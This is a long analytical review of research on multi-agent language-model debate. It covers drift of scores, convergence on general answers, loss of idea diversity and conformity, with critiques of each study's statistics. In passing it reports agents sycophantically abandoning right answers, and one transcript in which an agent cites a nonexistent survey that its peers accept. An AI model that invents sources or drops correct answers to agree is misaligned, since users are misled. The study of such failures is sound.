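| Following instructions (IFEval) | 20.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Filling a blank (WinoGrande) | 14.9 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
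| Algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 6.6 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

The measured drift rate is about ten times as high for debates on writing tasks as for those on StrategyQA, but the two rates count different kinds of event. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so its score can fall only if the agents abandon a right answer. The writing tasks were scored with BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's words are to those of a reference text. Almost any edit changes this score slightly, and even a tiny drop counts as drift, the same as a switch from right to wrong.

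One published transcript shows how minor an edit can be. The agents are translating a German sentence whose reference translation is "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." Their version is "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending." The agent playing a native English speaker finds "statement" too general and "arrogant" less exact than "presumptuous". One round later, all three agents accept "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending."

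The paper reports that the BLEU score for this example, which is based on the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, falls from 56.59 to 0. The choice between "statement" and "assertion" is a clear case of endless rewording. The agents arguably made the translation a little worse by dropping "arrogant", which is also the German word, but the new version clearly still has some value.

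Chance alone could produce high drift rates on such tasks. Suppose that each of the six revisions after round one is as likely to raise the score as to lower it by the same amount, whatever happened before. The probability that the score falls below its starting point at least once is then:

1 − C(12, 6) / 2¹² = 1 − 924 / 4,096 ≈ 77%

Here C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose six things out of twelve. With only three revisions, the probability would be 69%. A rate of 75% therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents were getting worse.

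The last two columns are better evidence that they were. If revisions were neutral, about as many debates would end with a higher score as with a lower one, but 69.9% of the translation debates ended lower and only 13.2% higher. The scoring may account for part of this decline. A first draft tends to use the most common phrasing, and the reference may too. If so, most rewording would make the translation less similar to the reference.

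Losses on the multiple-choice tasks are rarer but more serious. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) suggests a clearer way to count them, which is to divide the switches from right to wrong by the number of debates that began right, and the switches from wrong to right by the number that began wrong. On MMLU-Pro, 675 of Becker and colleagues' 1,119 debates began with the right answer, and 97 of those (14%) ended with a wrong one. Of the 444 that began wrong, 45 (10%) ended right, so accuracy fell from 60.3% to 55.7%. It also fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points with Qwen2-7B and when the agents edited a shared draft instead of voting.

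Recovery ranged from 8.5% of drifting debates in translation to 45.4% on ETHICS, a set of questions about everyday morality. Becker and colleagues conclude that agents recover less often when a task is subjective or needs complex reasoning. The figures for writing tasks fit the claim about subjectivity, although an equally good new wording doesn't count as a recovery unless it matches the reference equally well. The evidence on complexity is weaker. The paper lists both StrategyQA and AQUA-RAT as complex, but AQUA-RAT's recovery rate is about the same as that of WinoGrande, which isn't on the list. StrategyQA's low rate is based on about 12 recoveries among 65 drifting debates.

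### Results with newer models

The final version of the study by Becker and colleagues, published in March 2026, includes one test on a newer model, gpt-5-mini, in an appendix but doesn't discuss it in the text. Of 355 debates on MMLU-Pro, 58.9% got worse, 29.9% improved, 11.3% stayed wrong and none stayed right. At face value, the agents gave up the right answer in every debate that began with one, yet found it in 73% of the debates that began without it. That combination is hard to explain, so a fault in how the program extracted or scored the answers seems at least as likely as drift.

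Other recent results show smaller changes. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate was more accurate than a vote on the agents' initial answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma models and by 0.5 for Llama, though the Llama difference could be due to chance. The Llama average combines opposite changes, with accuracy rising from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions and falling from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

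Making agents continue after they agree doesn't always change their answer either. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) describes agents that decide whether a document is relevant to a search query. The researchers continued 651 debates that had reached agreement in round one until round five. In 96% of them, the agents still gave the same verdict after round two, and later rounds were about as stable. Because these agents chose between only two verdicts, they had no text to polish, which fits the low drift rates on multiple-choice questions. More rounds did harm in cases that were still ambiguous after round two, where the agents tended to agree wrongly that a document was irrelevant.

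### What annotators found in 170 excerpts

To find out why scores fell, Becker and colleagues asked three doctoral students and five research assistants in natural language processing to read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the three messages of the round in which the score dropped and the three from the round before. The annotators labelled only the later round and could choose several labels.

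The annotators marked lack of progress in 60 excerpts, low-quality feedback in 45, lack of clarity in 43 and task non-compliance in 35. They marked knowledge gaps and logical errors in 28 each, low-quality engagement in 25 and linguistic errors in 23. They found none of the listed problems in 29 excerpts.

These counts don't give a rate for either trivialization or focus diversion. The label "lack of clarity" covers overgeneralization, which is close to trivialization, but also overanalysis and insignificant changes, which are closer to diversion. An annotator could have chosen it for agents who swapped "statement" for "assertion" or for agents who reduced three causes to "several factors". "Lack of progress" covers agents who repeat an argument about a settled point, which is a diversion under the relevance test, but also agents who keep disagreeing about the deciding point without getting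 further, who are still on the question.

"Task non-compliance" includes both going off topic and failing to follow instructions. The paper's example is a failure to follow instructions. The agents have correctly chosen B on a biology question with four options. One of them then proposes a refinement of B, and the group, still discussing the same proteins and stretch of DNA, votes for an "Option B-variant" that isn't on the list.

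The annotators also saw too little to identify some diversions. A group that drifts from the question gradually over five rounds may look sensible in any two of them. When an excerpt ends with the score drop, annotators can't tell whether an odd question later proved useful. Each annotator read different excerpts, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed on labels.

All 170 excerpts came from debates that drifted, so the study can't show that the labelled problems are less common in debates that don't. That comparison matters because successful debates can contain errors too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer. A model that did not know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were as common in these debates as in failed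 ones, at 35% in both. Becker and colleagues note that lack of progress can't lower a score on its own, because the answer has to change first. They suggest that agents that run out of things to say start making small changes, some of which do damage.

### Falling scores on the same topic

A score can fall while the agents stay on the question. In another of the published transcripts, they must say what percentage of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 had been in a physical fight at school in the past year. They have the correct option, 19%, until one agent cites a nonexistent 2015 survey that puts the figure at 29%, and the others accept it. Every message in the excerpt is relevant, since a real survey with that result would have settled the matter. FOCUS records a full switch from right to wrong, although no focus diversion has occurred.

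Similar cases occur in mathematics. *The Cost of Consensus* examines 100 arithmetic problems that Ministral solved when it corrected its own work but got wrong in debate. In 96 of them, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer in round one, and in 56 a majority did. In an example from *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), five copies of a small model work on a competition problem, and more of them adopt the wrong answer after reading one another's work. Wrong solutions in that study were longer on average than right ones, so they took up more of what each agent read. However, a long, wrong solution still addresses the assigned problem, so it does not show a debate leaving the question.

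Agents can also wander from the question without losing points. In one IFEval debate, the task is to repeat a question about who played Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings* and then answer it. In round one, an agent with the persona of a pop culture enthusiast adds that Ian McKellen also appeared in the Hobbit films. Another agent says this isn't needed, the group votes to keep the plain answer, and the score stays perfect. In round two, the enthusiast explains that McKellen played both Gandalf the Grey and Gandalf the White, and the group includes the detail in its solution under numbered headings. The answer fails because it no longer begins with the question, which the task required. The agents had strayed just as far in round one, but the score fell only when the irrelevant material reached the answer.

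Becker and colleagues considered a measure based on what the agents say. They used a small language model to convert the task description and each message into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. For each round, they averaged the embeddings of the three messages and calculated how similar the average was to the task's embedding. A fall in this similarity would suggest that the discussion was moving away from the task.

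The researchers rejected the embedding-based measure for two main reasons. Embeddings capture complex reasoning poorly, and agents may discuss parts of a question separately, in words unlike the task's, before combining them into a correct answer. The measure is also biased towards some types of error, particularly task non-compliance, whereas the researchers wanted to study all types. Both measures fell most in round two, but across debates they were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.024, where 1 is perfect agreement.

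Those are good reasons in a study of falling scores. The second is less of an objection in a study of focus diversion, which needs a measure that is sensitive to off-topic talk. The near-zero correlation is also informative, because it suggests that a drop in the score is a poor guide to whether the agents have moved away from the wording of the task. But text can be similar to the task without being relevant to it, and relevant without being similar. Agents who merely repeated the question would have very high similarity, and a discussion of Gandalf's two colours would probably stay close to a question about Gandalf, while Agent C's useful query about the college timetable would count as a departure.

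Two other content-based measures cover related problems. *The Deliberative Illusion* counts which of the original facts the agents still mention, but not what else they discuss. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) measures faithfulness, roughly how well the evidence supports the reasoning. In five-round debates between copies of GPT-4o, faithfulness fell from 0.156 in round one to 0.125 in round four, then rose slightly to 0.131. The largest drop came between the first two rounds, when the agents first read one another's arguments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a 2024 model, it fell from 0.172 to 0.133 by round three. Unsupported reasoning may still address the point at issue, as the invented survey did, so this score would pick up much that isn't diversion and miss some diversions.

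### Failures in debates about code

Programming makes some diversions easier to recognize, because a test can show whether two versions of a program behave alike. Chun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate*, studied debates on four coding tasks: predicting a program's input from its output, predicting its output from its input, translating programs between Java and Python, and describing code in plain language. Three agents debated, and a judge, also a language model, picked the best answer. The judge found no answer acceptable in 786 debates, about 17% of the total. Such a rejection is not the same as a failed test or a falling FOCUS score.

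The most common pattern among these failures, with 465 debates, was ending divergence, in which most agents agree at the start and disagree by the end. Another 219 debates began and ended in disagreement, and in 102 the agents moved from disagreement to agreement on a bad answer. GPT-4o assigned most of these labels after two of the researchers had classified a sample of 260 debates. The researchers put 77% of their sample under ending divergence, compared with 59% in the full count, so the exact share is uncertain.

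Three of the researchers then read the logs to find out why debates diverged. In 159 of the diverging debates they found answer drift, where agents began with the same answer but found different faults in it from round to round and ended with different answers. In 128 the cause was disagreement in details, where agents shared the general answer but disagreed on specifics.

Program translation accounted for most of these cases, 120 of the 159 and 98 of the 128. A loop can be written in several ways in the new language, and agents who look at different aspects of it can keep proposing changes. When the agents had to predict an exact input or output, they more often kept their first answers. This resembles the contrast in the drift study between writing tasks and multiple-choice questions. Code difficulty doesn't seem to explain the failures, since programs in failed and successful debates were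 about equally complex.

Whether a disagreement over details is a diversion depends on the detail. If one agent wants a "for" loop and another a "while" loop, and both versions give the same result for every input, the choice changes nothing except perhaps readability. But integer division of −7 by 2 gives −3 in Java and −4 in Python, so an agent that insists on that detail may be preventing a bug. Chun and colleagues count both kinds of disagreement together. The instructions may also have caused some of the answer drift, because after translating a program the agents had to look for syntax errors and then for errors in meaning.

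Context decay is the category closest to leaving the question. In it, agents rely more and more on one another's responses and lose information from the original source. The researchers found it in 110 of the 786 debates. The prompt template included the original code along with the debate history, so the agents could have gone back to it. Keeping the source in the prompt may reduce such losses without preventing them.

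A larger classification has no category for going off topic. Pitre and colleagues sorted the errors in 3,211 failed debates between open models, including the newer GPT-OSS, on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. A debate could receive several labels. Agents misinterpreted the question in 351 debates and contributed little of use in 186. In 790, the answer changed over the rounds without a clear reason. Pitre and colleagues also call this answer drift, although their agents need not have started in agreement. The most common label, given to 1,993 debates, was persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken interpretation or line of reasoning after someone has offered a correction. If they have misread the question, everything they say may be irrelevant to it, but more often the label means that they held on to an early wrong answer.

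The missing category could simply reflect how a model sorted the errors, so human annotations are a useful check. Annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 of the failed debates before they saw any labels, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted an existing label. If agents had often changed the subject outright, fewer of the errors should have fitted. But every debate in the collection had an answer key, and agents choosing between fixed options have less room to drift off topic than agents answering an open question, such as why bus ridership fell.

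The same data hint that agents in unstable debates are more likely to lose track of the question. In 10.4% of debates where the group began switching back and forth between answers, agents later misread the question, 1.39 times the rate at the same stage in debates without such switching. Pitre and colleagues suggest that the instability may make agents lose focus on the task. But an ambiguous question could also cause both the switching and the misreading, and the timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

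## Why the general answer has an advantage

Agents may settle on a general answer because the discussion pushes them towards it, or because their model tends to write general answers anyway. A better debate procedure might reduce the first problem by stopping agents from weakening one another's claims, but it can't restore details that no agent mentioned in the first round.

### General arguments in single essays

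*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined single essays by language models rather than debates, so its results can show where a debate might start but not what happens during one.

The human essays came from two publications. In Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018, invited contributors each wrote an answer to the same question. The researchers used 1,039 of these essays from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then answered the same questions. In the basic condition, each model saw only the question.

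A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and its sub-arguments, meaning the separate claims, pieces of evidence and qualifications that support the main argument. It compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and Gemini agreed with each of them on whether a pair matched 93% of the time.

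An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compared groups at the same sample size, m. If dᵢ is the number of arguments in group G that match argument i, and |G| is the size of the group, the unique rate is:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) × Σᵢ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

The fraction after the summation sign is the chance that a random sample containing argument i contains no match for it. Suppose five essays discuss the bus question. Two blame the evening cut, and the other three each name a different cause. In the full group, three of the five arguments (60%) are unique. If an essay that blames the evening cut is drawn in a sample of three, it has a 50% chance of appearing without its match, so the average rate rises to 80%.

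In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. But people who defend different conclusions will give different reasons, so it is more informative to compare essays that make the same main argument. In 16 of the *Times* debates, at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. Among those essays, 41.0% of the people's sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. A looser comparison in 16 *Boston Review* forums gave 42.2% and 16.3%, so short essays alone don't explain the gap.

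The human figures may be unusually high, because editors tend to invite contributors who will say different things. To give the models some of the same variety, Kim and colleagues gave them a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography. When one model wrote on behalf of several people in turn, an average of 18.4% of its sub-arguments were unique. Asking the models for a diverse set of essays raised the rate to 22.9%, still far below the human rate of 41.0%.

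A repeated answer isn't necessarily a general one, since five models could all repeat one precise figure. The evidence on generality is qualitative. The researchers found that people more often supported their arguments with particular events or concrete measures, while models more often used abstract concepts, unnamed research and hedged recommendations. On cybersecurity, for example, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software patching, whereas a model observed that a breach harms the public as well as the company. But the list of abstract solutions also includes a model's proposal to make crime laboratories independent of police and prosecutors, which is specific enough for a legislature to act on.

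One *Times* debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the habits that prevent disease and stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote that hygiene standards differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

When the researchers asked all five models for diverse essays and pooled the results, the essays contained 98.1% of the main arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The missed arguments more often involved specific examples or narrow proposals. As with the facts in DelibTrace, part of this difference may be because broad statements are easier to match.

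Training could be one reason for these habits. Developers often train models using reward models, programs that predict which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers tested two reward models and four other automatic evaluators on essays with common and unique main arguments. All six favoured the common argument, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of these results could be due to chance. A model that judges a debate might have the same preference. Still, a common argument can be quite specific, so this is only indirect evidence that training rewards generality.

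### How earlier messages change the next answer

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) offers a mathematical account of what happens once agents read one another's messages. It starts from latent concepts, the unstated ideas behind a text. On this view, a model that reads a question infers which ideas might lie behind it and then writes something that fits them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the latent concept is the scene in which a character reads the letter aloud.

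Let x be the question, z₁ to zₙ the messages from the last round, and Z all of those messages together. Let φᵢ stand for the fixed properties of agent i's model, such as its training, and yᵢ for the agent's next message. The probability of that message is a sum over all concepts θ:

P(yᵢ | Z, x, φᵢ) ∝ Σ_θ P(yᵢ | θ, φᵢ) × P(x | θ, φᵢ) × P(θ | φᵢ) × [P(z₁ | θ, φᵢ) × … × P(zₙ | θ, φᵢ)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The three factors before the square brackets determine what the agent would write without any peers: how well the new message fits a concept, how well the question fits it, and how much weight the model initially gives it. The factors in brackets reweight each concept by how likely it makes the messages the agent has just read. Because these factors multiply, a concept that makes even one message very unlikely loses most of its weight.

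The formula makes the strong assumption that once the concept is known, neither the question nor the other messages affect what the agent writes. In the gem problem, an agent used its peer's working to correct its own. For the theory to cover that case, the concept would have to include the peer's working. The proof also assumes that the messages are independent given the concept. In a real debate, three agents may all be repeating one agent's guess, and the formula would count it three times. Counting it this way would be a mistake when weighing evidence, but a language model may in fact respond as if it did so.

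Estornell and Liu derive a result about majorities from this formula. Suppose m messages fit one concept best, and the number of other messages is fixed. As m grows, the next answer comes to depend on that concept alone, and even the original question stops mattering. Each extra message multiplies the relative weight of every rival concept by a number below 1. If that number is 0.5, five extra messages reduce a rival to about 3% of its earlier relative weight.

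They also show that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round will change the most likely concept approaches zero. The expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Most debates in published experiments have only a few agents, so the results for very large groups show a tendency and don't predict how a debate among three agents will end.

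In a test of the majority effect, GPT-3.5, two Llama models and a Mistral model each received 11 messages, and the number giving a randomly chosen answer varied. All four models became more likely to give that answer as more of the messages contained it. This agrees with the theory, but simple conformity would produce the same pattern.

### Three specific messages and one general answer

The formula suggests how a general answer could win a debate in which nobody argued for it. Estornell and Liu did not test this inference, and neither the theorems nor the experiments concern how specific an answer is. The following example is invented.

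Suppose an agent considers four explanations for the fall in bus ridership: the evening cut, the fare increase, the college's online classes, and a general explanation that several factors contributed. After reading the question, it gives each a probability of 0.25. It then reads three messages, each supporting a different specific cause. Each message has a probability of 0.8 under the specific explanation it supports, 0.1 under the other two specific explanations, and 0.5 under the general one.

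The weight of the general explanation is now 0.25 × 0.5³ = 0.03125. Each specific explanation has a weight of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. Dividing by the total gives:

0.03125 / (0.03125 + 3 × 0.002) ≈ 0.84

The table shows how the probabilities change if the agent reads the messages one at a time.

| Messages read so far | General | Evening cut | Fare | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
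| Evening cut | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Evening cut, fare | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Evening cut, fare, college | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After one message, the evening cut is the better supported explanation. The general explanation becomes better supported only when the messages conflict, because it fits all three moderately well, while each specific explanation fits one message well and the other two badly.

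This result depends on the assumed probability of 0.5. The messages favor the general explanation only if that probability is above 0.2, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1. If every message must support exactly one of the three causes, the probabilities of the three kinds of message under the general explanation can't add up to more than 1, so they can average at most one-third. A value of 0.5 therefore makes sense only if a message can support several causes at once.

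The next table gives the final probability of the general explanation under three versions of this assumption.

| What the three messages support | Assumed probability 0.5 | Assumed probability 1/3 | Assumed probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different causes | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Evening cut twice, fare once | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Evening cut three times | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The general explanation does best when the agents disagree. If all three blame the evening cut, the general explanation loses under every version, as the majority result suggests. When the assumed probability is one-third, two of the three messages are enough to put the evening cut ahead, at 0.58.

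If models favour general arguments from the outset, as the essay study suggests, equal starting probabilities understate the general explanation's advantage. Suppose the general explanation starts at 0.4 and the others at 0.2 each. Three conflicting messages then raise it to 0.76, even with the assumed probability at one-third. In the next round, most agents would probably write general messages themselves, and the majority effect would help keep the group there.

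Such a shift can be justified. If three agents have separate evidence for three causes, a fourth has good reason to believe that several factors contributed. This general explanation differs from the general claim in the specificity test, which is true whenever the specific claim is. An agent whose only goal is to avoid being wrong should therefore always prefer that general claim, whatever the other agents say.

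Two such claims can both be true, so probability isn't divided between them as it is among the four explanations. The illustration applies to trivialization only if the concepts are intentions, such as giving a balanced overview or making the case against the evening cut. An agent that intends to give a balanced overview will tend to write "several factors" even if it could defend something more precise.

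A list of four concepts is also a simplification, because latent concepts need not be countable or have a nameable meaning, as Kim and Torr (2025) point out in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, which uses the same theory. They also argue that a prompt's wording changes the weights of these concepts before any debate begins. For example, a model may answer differently when asked for evidence that small doses of MSG are harmful than when asked for evidence against that view. By analogy, "What factors reduced ridership?" may invite a more general answer than "Which change cost the most trips?" However, Kim and Torr tested how wording affects accuracy, not specificity.

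### Whether groups return to the model's own answer

If agents have a default answer, a debate could bring them back to it even when they start with a different one. *The Deliberative Illusion* tests this for yes-or-no answers. In its DelibTrace debates, agents start with assigned stances and partial facts. The researchers also gave the same model the full background of each case and asked for its answer without any discussion. They compared this answer, called the model prior, with the majority view at the end of the debate, counting a tie as yes.

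The two answers matched in 72.3% to 75.6% of cases for GPT-4.1, 65.6% to 73.1% for Qwen and 58.7% to 70.6% for Gemini, depending on the type of case and the network. *The Deliberative Illusion* concludes that discussion often moves a group towards the position its model already favours.

However, two unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question will often match by chance. If the groups say yes in a share a of cases and the model says yes in a share b, the expected rate of chance matches is:

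ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two parties answer yes or no independently, their answers match 50% of the time when either one says yes half the time. The match rate is 68% if both say yes in 80% of cases, and 74.5% if both say yes in 85%, which is close to the highest match rate in the study. The paper doesn't give the shares of yes answers, so readers can't work out the match rate expected by chance.

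Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A match rate of 75.6% gives a kappa of 0.51 if chance agreement is 50%, but only 0.24 if it is 68%. The lowest match rate, 58.7%, gives a kappa of 0.17 in the first case and a negative one in the second.

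Even agreement well above chance could come from the evidence, because the model read all the facts before it answered directly, and the agents held the same facts between them when the debate began. Comparing the GPT-4.1 groups with the direct answers of Gemini and Qwen as well would help test this. If the groups matched GPT-4.1's answers much more often than the other models' answers, the facts alone would be a less likely explanation.

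Even a strong result would apply only to yes-or-no answers. It would suggest that groups return to a default position, but it would not show that the default is a general answer.

### Shared context and similar proposals

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put more of the blame on the discussion. They use the term "structural coupling" for the way agents lose their independence by responding to the same history, so that the group explores fewer ideas. In their experiments, a group of agents discusses a research topic in artificial intelligence for several rounds, then produces one research proposal based on the topic and the entire shared history. For each set-up, they planned 50 discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly with copies of DeepSeek-V3.

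The transcripts show how a shared history can narrow a discussion. In one group on causal reasoning, a leader sets the direction, a collaborator begins by building on the leader's framing, and no agent proposes another direction. In a group whose agents play first-year doctoral students, one asks how researchers can check their causal assumptions when they don't know the true causal structure, a problem nobody had raised. Across a sample of 400 discussions of each kind, the average similarity of later messages to the opening one was 0.63 with a leader and 0.44 among the students. This is weak evidence of a general effect, though, because the leader's job was to tell the others what to discuss.

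The main measure in Chen and colleagues is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct proposals a collection effectively contains. A program converts each proposal to an embedding and compares every pair. The resulting similarities form a matrix K, with one row and one column per proposal. Dividing K by the number of proposals, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. These describe how evenly the collection spreads over different directions of meaning. The score is:

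Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when all the proposals are identical, to n, the number of proposals, when no two have anything in common. For two proposals with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. Five doctoral students judged which collection in each pair was more diverse, and the score matched their majority view in 87% of cases.

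The average score within a topic was 3.09 for groups of three agents, 3.22 for four, 3.24 for five, 3.37 for six and 3.32 for seven. Chen and colleagues divide each score by the number of agents, find that the result falls from 1.03 to 0.47, and conclude that additional agents increasingly overlap with existing ones.

That division is hard to justify. Each score describes 50 proposals from 50 separate groups, not the ideas of the agents within one group. The highest possible score is 50 whether a group has three members or seven, and there is no reason to expect that doubling the members would double the variety among the final proposals. The undivided scores show a small increase in variety, but they start at three agents, so they can't show whether discussion produces less variety than one agent working alone.

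These separate groups never read one another's messages, so the similarity of their proposals must come from something other than a shared conversation, such as the topic, the prompts or the model. Another experiment points to the model. When the researchers replaced three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with one copy each of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the average score for the student groups rose from 2.75 to 3.40, with an increase in 19 of the 20 topics.

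**Role structure.** The researchers also compared five kinds of group. They report both scores for the proposals on all topics together and average scores within each topic. Two of the within-topic values below, 2.53 and 1.66, follow from differences the paper reports.

| Group | All topics together | Average within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.75 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
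| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

The scores in the first column aren't literal counts of ideas, since the proposals cover 20 topics and even the highest score is only about 8. The ranking also changes with the scoring method. The paper's appendices contain conflicting values for the senior researchers without distinct roles, which place them either first or last within topics.

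In another experiment, all the agents spoke as equals, and those playing senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than those playing juniors (average scores of 3.02 and 2.89). Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because groups with an explicit leader have the second-highest score with all topics combined.

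A more direct test of shared context is to have agents write their first contributions without seeing anyone else's. If a shared history narrows the range of ideas, this should increase variety. With agents playing senior researchers, variety fell. The average score was 3.13 when the agents could see the full history throughout and 2.67 with a blind first round, which scored lower on all 20 topics. Among the students, the two versions scored about the same. With GPT-5.1, the blind version scored 2.53, between 1.66 for the standard discussion and 2.82 for the version with the full history. The procedures differed in other ways, such as when the leader spoke, but these results are hard to reconcile with shared history as the main cause.

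Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more generality. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts from different fields converge on "safe, high-level generalities", and some of the titles fit this description. One expert group proposed "Biologically-Constrained Computational Models for Enhanced Clinical Neuroscience Applications", while a student group wanted to study the link between hippocampal replay and memory consolidation.

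But the paper's ratings don't support the claim. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60 proposals from each of the five kinds of group for specificity on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts' proposals had the highest average, 8.20, and the students' averaged 8.03. The experts may have repeated a narrow set of ideas without making them vaguer. The format probably helped keep the proposals specific, because each one had to include a hypothesis, a method and a step-by-step experiment plan. Agents that only have to explain why bus ridership fell can answer with one vague sentence.

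## Agreement through persuasion, social pressure or chance

Agents may also arrive at vague answers because they are under pressure to agree. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Their training or their prompts push agents to agree with one another.
2. A weaker claim is easier for every agent to accept than a specific one.
3. Agents therefore give up their specific claims and retreat to a weaker one.

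Experiments directly support part of the first step, because agents express far more agreement when their prompts ask for it. The part about training is less certain. Human raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and two studies, one by Wynn and colleagues and *The Cost of Consensus*, suggest that training on human ratings makes agents sycophantic, or too ready to agree. But both studies tested only finished chat models, so they can't show what the training changed.

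The second step follows mostly from logic, since a specific claim implies any more general version of it. All three agents in the bus debate can accept that several factors reduced ridership. But models don't always follow such implications, and an agent might reject a vague claim because it is unhelpful. Researchers could test this by showing agents a specific claim and a weaker version of it, but the main studies of conformity don't do this.

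The third step is the least certain, because agents can agree without retreating to vaguer claims. Agents B and C could drop their own explanations and adopt Agent A's claim that the evening cut led to 110,000 fewer trips. If they had no good reason to do so, this would be conformity, but the claim would be as specific as before. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where agents can conform only by switching to another answer, so it measures how agents change their answers, not whether their claims lose detail.

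A changed answer isn't always a sign of social pressure. The agent may have been persuaded by a good argument, or it may have answered differently simply because it was prompted again.

### Right answers that agents give up

Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three tests and then revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers ran everything five times and compared the final majority vote with a vote on the agents' first answers.

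On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, debate lowered average accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell in seven groups and rose in three on MMLU, and fell in four and rose in six on grade-school mathematics. The largest loss (12.0 points, for one Llama and two Mistral agents) and the largest gain (5.6 points, for a group with one agent of each model) were both on MMLU. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

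Across all rounds, more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence, but disagreement from two peers is also a reason to reconsider, and the questions on which an agent stands alone are probably harder. There was also no comparison group of agents that revised alone, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answers anyway.

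In another experiment, the prompt included a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, with an instruction to maximize the total. The payoff did not significantly reduce harmful changes, and in many cases they increased. This suggests that not being told accuracy matters is not the only reason agents abandon right answers. But the payoff gave agents no new way to tell which answer was right, and both versions of the prompt included a request for "an updated answer", which may encourage agents to make changes.

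Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure sycophancy itself. Two or three agents, copies of Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture, debated questions from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA for five rounds. The main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right:

Disagreement collapse rate = debates of this kind that do not end with every agent right / all debates of this kind

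With two agents and no judge, the collapse rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. With three agents, it was 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA. A debate also counts as collapsed if the agents go on disagreeing, so the name is a little misleading. For comparison, two agents who settled every such disagreement by tossing a coin would have a rate of 50%.

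To test whether sycophancy was responsible, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (only repeating the others). Across the CommonsenseQA debates without a judge, this score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents abandoned correct answers.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so an agent that often changed its answer could easily score high on both measures. The debate prompts also limited each explanation to 100 words, which left agents little room to give a good reason for changing their minds or to cite any specific evidence.

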